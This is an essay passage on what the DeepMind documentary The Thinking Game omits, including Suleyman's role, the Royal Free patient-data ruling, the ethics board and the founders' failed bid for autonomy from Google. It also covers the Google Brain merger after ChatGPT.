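There is a strong case that Suleyman belongs in the story of *The Thinking Game*. Stimpson noted in his review that the film in effect starts with the founding of DeepMind, and Suleyman was still at the laboratory when Kohs began filming. Fortune's *DeepMind* page lists a Bloomberg story from 21 August 2019 about DeepMind placing him on leave, and he later moved to Google.

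Huxiu's essay gives a less innocent explanation, that Suleyman had to leave after employees complained about his harsh management and Hassabis then tried to erase him from DeepMind's history. The essay doesn't give its evidence for the claim about Hassabis. The source may be Mallaby's biography, since Mallaby interviewed Hassabis's estranged co-founder, presumably Suleyman. In March 2024, three months before the film's premiere, Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI business, so a generous account of his role at DeepMind would have been publicity for a competitor.

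The evidence suggests that Suleyman had become unwelcome, but it doesn't show that anyone told Kohs to leave him out. Suleyman may have declined an interview, or Kohs may have found two founders easier to introduce than three. Kohs could still have named him in a sentence without interviewing him.

### Patient records at the Royal Free

Suleyman's largest project at DeepMind was in health care. In September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust that runs a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google's British company for DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records could identify people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy. DeepMind was testing a system to detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors can easily miss.

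In July 2017, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the trust had broken the law. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), one of the failings was that the trust had not told patients enough about the use of their records in the test. The regulator asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices. It did not impose a fine, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) noted. The ruling was against the hospital trust, not DeepMind, which is easy to miss when Tianpan calls the episode "the NHS data scandal". Mallaby gives the episode a chapter.

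Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes in detail what happened next, which has more to do with Google's power over DeepMind. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis refused several interview requests. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. He had also set up a panel of respected outsiders to review the health work.

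In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind's health division. The hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospitals' consent, and that the change didn't allow Google to use patient data in its other products. If so, Suleyman's promise about the data may have held, but Google was still able to take over the division on whose behalf he had made it.

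The outside panel could criticise DeepMind in public, but it had no power to stop this or anything else the company did. One member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, according to several people who knew about it. He had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who headed the panel, defended it by saying that its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

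Google would not have liked a scene about the hospital case. But the summaries of the film also leave out DeepMind's more flattering practical work, such as software that spots eye disease in scans and a system for cooling Google's data centres more cheaply. If someone had been removing only embarrassing material, the eye scans would probably have stayed. Kohs went from games to proteins and skipped almost everything else, so he more likely left out the hospital case because it was outside his story than because it was embarrassing.

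### The sale to Google, as the film tells it

The same explanation can't account for the omission of the dispute over control, because Kohs gives the sale to Google substantial attention in *The Thinking Game*. The price was £400 million, about $660 million at the time, and Hassabis presents the deal as a way to reach AGI sooner. The Marketing AI Institute called this one of the film's most revealing moments and discussed it under the heading "Prioritizing Time Over Money".

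Someone in the film raises the worry that a commercial company might not understand the value of research or let it develop without demanding quick profits. The film presents Google as a company that would do both. A speaker who began mentoring Hassabis after the purchase, and so was probably from Google, describes him as "fundamentally" a scientist. According to WordSpike's summary, DeepMind stays in London and works independently on pure research rather than products.

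Much of this was true. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone in 2017 and lost £282 million that year, but Google kept funding it. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had so far interfered little with the research. Few other owners would have paid that much for programs that played games, and without the money there might have been no AlphaFold.

Hodson's account differs from the film's on whether Hassabis had to sell DeepMind. Hodson reported that the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. Huxiu adds that Hassabis was tired of proving DeepMind's worth to investors in repeated funding rounds. These accounts are compatible if DeepMind could have survived alone but would have reached AGI more slowly. In that case, Hassabis gave up some control in exchange for speed, and the film covers the faster progress much more than the loss of control.

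Viewers learn that DeepMind's investors were reluctant to sell, but the summaries don't include one investor's reason. According to Huxiu, Elon Musk thought AGI was too important and dangerous for a commercial company like Google to own, and he proposed that one of his own companies, Tesla or SpaceX, buy DeepMind instead. He was therefore not a neutral judge of who should own DeepMind, but he had raised the question of control before the sale was complete.

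### The ethics board

On the day Google's purchase of DeepMind became public, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to make sure nobody abused the technology. He cited two people who knew about the deal and called this an unusual step.

Almost nobody outside the company could tell whether the board did anything. In January 2017 The Guardian wrote that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on it, what it discussed, or whether it had officially met. The newspaper had asked several times in three years and got one answer on the record. According to Huxiu, Hassabis invited Musk to join the board, and both Hassabis and Google came to regret it. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, so the board would have included a rival.

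Hodson gave the fullest description of the board's powers. He reported that before the sale, DeepMind and Google had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. A person familiar with the deal told him that the agreement was more than cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the text has never been published.

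A board like this belongs in a film about building AGI and its dangers, and it had existed on paper since 2014, so neither the story nor the filming dates can explain why it is missing. Kohs includes another of the sale's conditions, Google's promise on military use. DeepMind's secrecy can explain the omission, since there may have been no meetings to film and nobody willing to describe them. Hodson also reported that DeepMind managed its publicity carefully to avoid scaring people with the prospect of AGI, and explaining why AGI needed a special board would have meant explaining what might go wrong.

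DeepMind did discuss ethics publicly when it suited the company. On 3 October 2017, within days of *AlphaGo*'s cinema release, it announced a research unit on the effects of AI on society. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that "technology is not value neutral" and that technologists must take responsibility for its effects. In *The Thinking Game*, Hassabis says that technology is neutral, the opposite of what his company had published years before the film came out. Viewers would have learned something from hearing him discuss the difference.

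### The talks that failed

The founders evidently didn't think the 2014 agreement was enough, because they spent years asking Google for more. In May 2021, Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the negotiations the month before. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces parts of her article. Among other ideas, the founders had wanted a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as what they were developing.

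According to Olson's sources, Hassabis gave his staff the news on a video call and added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Fudzilla, summarising the same report, noted that Suleyman, by then at Google, was on the board. Two years earlier, in 2019, Hodson had described a board that could keep AGI out of Google's hands.

Hodson and Olson may have been describing different bodies. Hodson's might have had authority only over a finished AGI, while Olson's reviewed everyday research. Google might also have replaced one with the other. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the contract. But if the board Hodson described had been as powerful as his source believed, the founders would have had less reason to negotiate for years. Hassabis later told Mallaby that he had given up on guarantees that didn't depend on trusting Google,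 which also suggests the old agreement was weak or had lapsed.

Olson returned to the struggle in *Supremacy* (2024), a book about the race between Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman. She describes a plan to make DeepMind a "global interest company", with duties to the world as well as to its owner. Mallaby devotes a whole chapter to the attempts to leave Google. Both journalists, working separately, treated the episode as a major part of DeepMind's history, and it took place largely while Kohs was filming.

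| Date | What the film covers | What was happening over control |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Google agrees to an ethics board |
| Late 2018 | AlphaFold wins its first protein contest | Google announces its takeover of DeepMind's health division |
| Late 2020 | AlphaFold solves the protein problem | The founders are still negotiating with Google |
| April 2021 | The months between AlphaFold's victory and its public release | Google ends the talks |
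| April 2023 | Apparently nothing | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain |
| November 2023 | A news report on the Bletchley Park safety summit | DeepMind is already part of the merged unit |

Kohs may not have known about the talks while they were going on, since they were secret and full access to a laboratory doesn't necessarily include its lawyers' meetings. But Olson's article appeared three years before the premiere, which left him time to ask Hassabis about them. He may have thought corporate law would bore an audience already struggling with the science.

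More likely, the subject was unwelcome. Google had refused what the founders asked for, and it reportedly paid for the film and owns it. Hassabis disliked Mallaby's chapter on the same events, though he may have objected only to how Mallaby told the story. Hodson also thought favourable publicity was one of DeepMind's main sources of bargaining power inside Google, and called the Go match a "PR coup". A film that showed the laboratory at odds with its owner would have lost it some of that goodwill. Everyone involved may have understood, without discussing it, that the film should avoid the subject, and none of this proves that anyone cut a scene.

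### Why control matters for safety

*The Thinking Game* makes its case for trusting DeepMind with AGI mostly by showing the character of the people there. If Hassabis had decided that a new system was too dangerous to release and Google's chief executive had disagreed, Hassabis could have argued, threatened to resign or gone to the newspapers. But he would have needed a legal right to stop the release himself, and the founders had tried for years to get one.

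Hassabis did have some informal power. Hodson found that many employees were more loyal to him than to Google, which had reason to listen to him because it would have hated to see them follow him to Facebook or Apple. But this is a weak safeguard for AGI, because it gets weaker as soon as Google can manage without those employees, and a system that could do their jobs would help Google manage without them.

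The film leaves out the founders' reasoning, which is a more serious omission than the details of the negotiations. They believed that no single corporation should control the technology they were building, but one kept control of it. Viewers see the sale as a step towards AGI but don't hear that the founders came to think its terms weren't safe enough.

An independent DeepMind would not necessarily have been safer. It would still have needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and whoever supplied the money would have had influence. If the founders had controlled the ethics board, as Hodson's account suggests they might have, they would have been judging their own work. Even a nonprofit board with full legal power can be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

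Slashdot readers had a simpler objection. One told the founders that they had sold their souls in 2014 and couldn't expect to be free again, and another was amazed that anyone would be surprised that the company paying the salaries wanted control. They have a fair point about ownership, but they also accept that Google was in charge, which makes the film's picture of an independent laboratory harder to defend. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's article on Olson's report, described an owner that covered large losses and badly wanted to make money from the researchers.

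### ChatGPT and the merger

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 soon gave Google a much more urgent reason to want that. Google rushed out a rival called Bard, which made a factual mistake in its launch demonstration. Google's market value then fell by more than $100 billion, according to Huxiu. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Within two years, DeepMind had gone from asking for a separate legal structure to helping rescue Google's main business.

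Huxiu describes Hassabis as welcoming the merger and thinks that DeepMind in some ways swallowed Google Brain, so the merger was not simply a defeat for him. He reportedly said that AI had reached a point where making products would no longer distract him from AGI. He also said that people shouldn't take him for a scientist, because he was really a product designer. He may have been half joking, but this is nearly the opposite of what the mentor says about him in the film.

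The films also seem to leave out DeepMind's late start on language models. Huxiu, citing the biography, reports that a researcher joined DeepMind from OpenAI in autumn 2019, when DeepMind was busy with *StarCraft*. He knew that OpenAI was building a language model ten times the size of its last one, but he couldn't reveal a former employer's secret. Instead, he sent Hassabis an article he had already published, "Language Is Enough", hoping Hassabis would take the hint. DeepMind began a large language model in 2020 and planned to give it 64 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, but OpenAI then released one with 175 billion.

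Huxiu's essay wrongly lists the first AlphaFold among programs that learned by trial and error, so it should be read with some care. But Hodson had already reported doubts about DeepMind's method in 2019. Current and former researchers told him that the laboratory might never reach AGI through games, because games give a program a clear score and the real world seldom does. He also pointed out that DeepMind's *Breakout* program would fail if someone moved the paddle even slightly higher on the screen. The film presents that program as an early example of general intelligence, and nobody in it mentions this weakness.

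An audience interested in AGI would want to know that a rival, OpenAI, had taken the lead with a different method. Kohs had time to include this in *The Thinking Game*, which uses news footage from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. The opening news clips, which the summaries cover only briefly, may mention ChatGPT.

The shape of the story is still the best explanation for leaving out the merger. AlphaFold's victory gives the film its climax, and a merger two years later would have been awkward to add after it. The merger was also no secret, since Google had announced it proudly. Google might have been less happy with scenes about Bard or about falling behind OpenAI, and the evidence can't show whether Kohs filmed any. He did include the phone assistant, which is the kind of product Google wanted from the merged laboratory. But the film doesn't explain how researchers who had sold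 their company to do pure research came to be making it.
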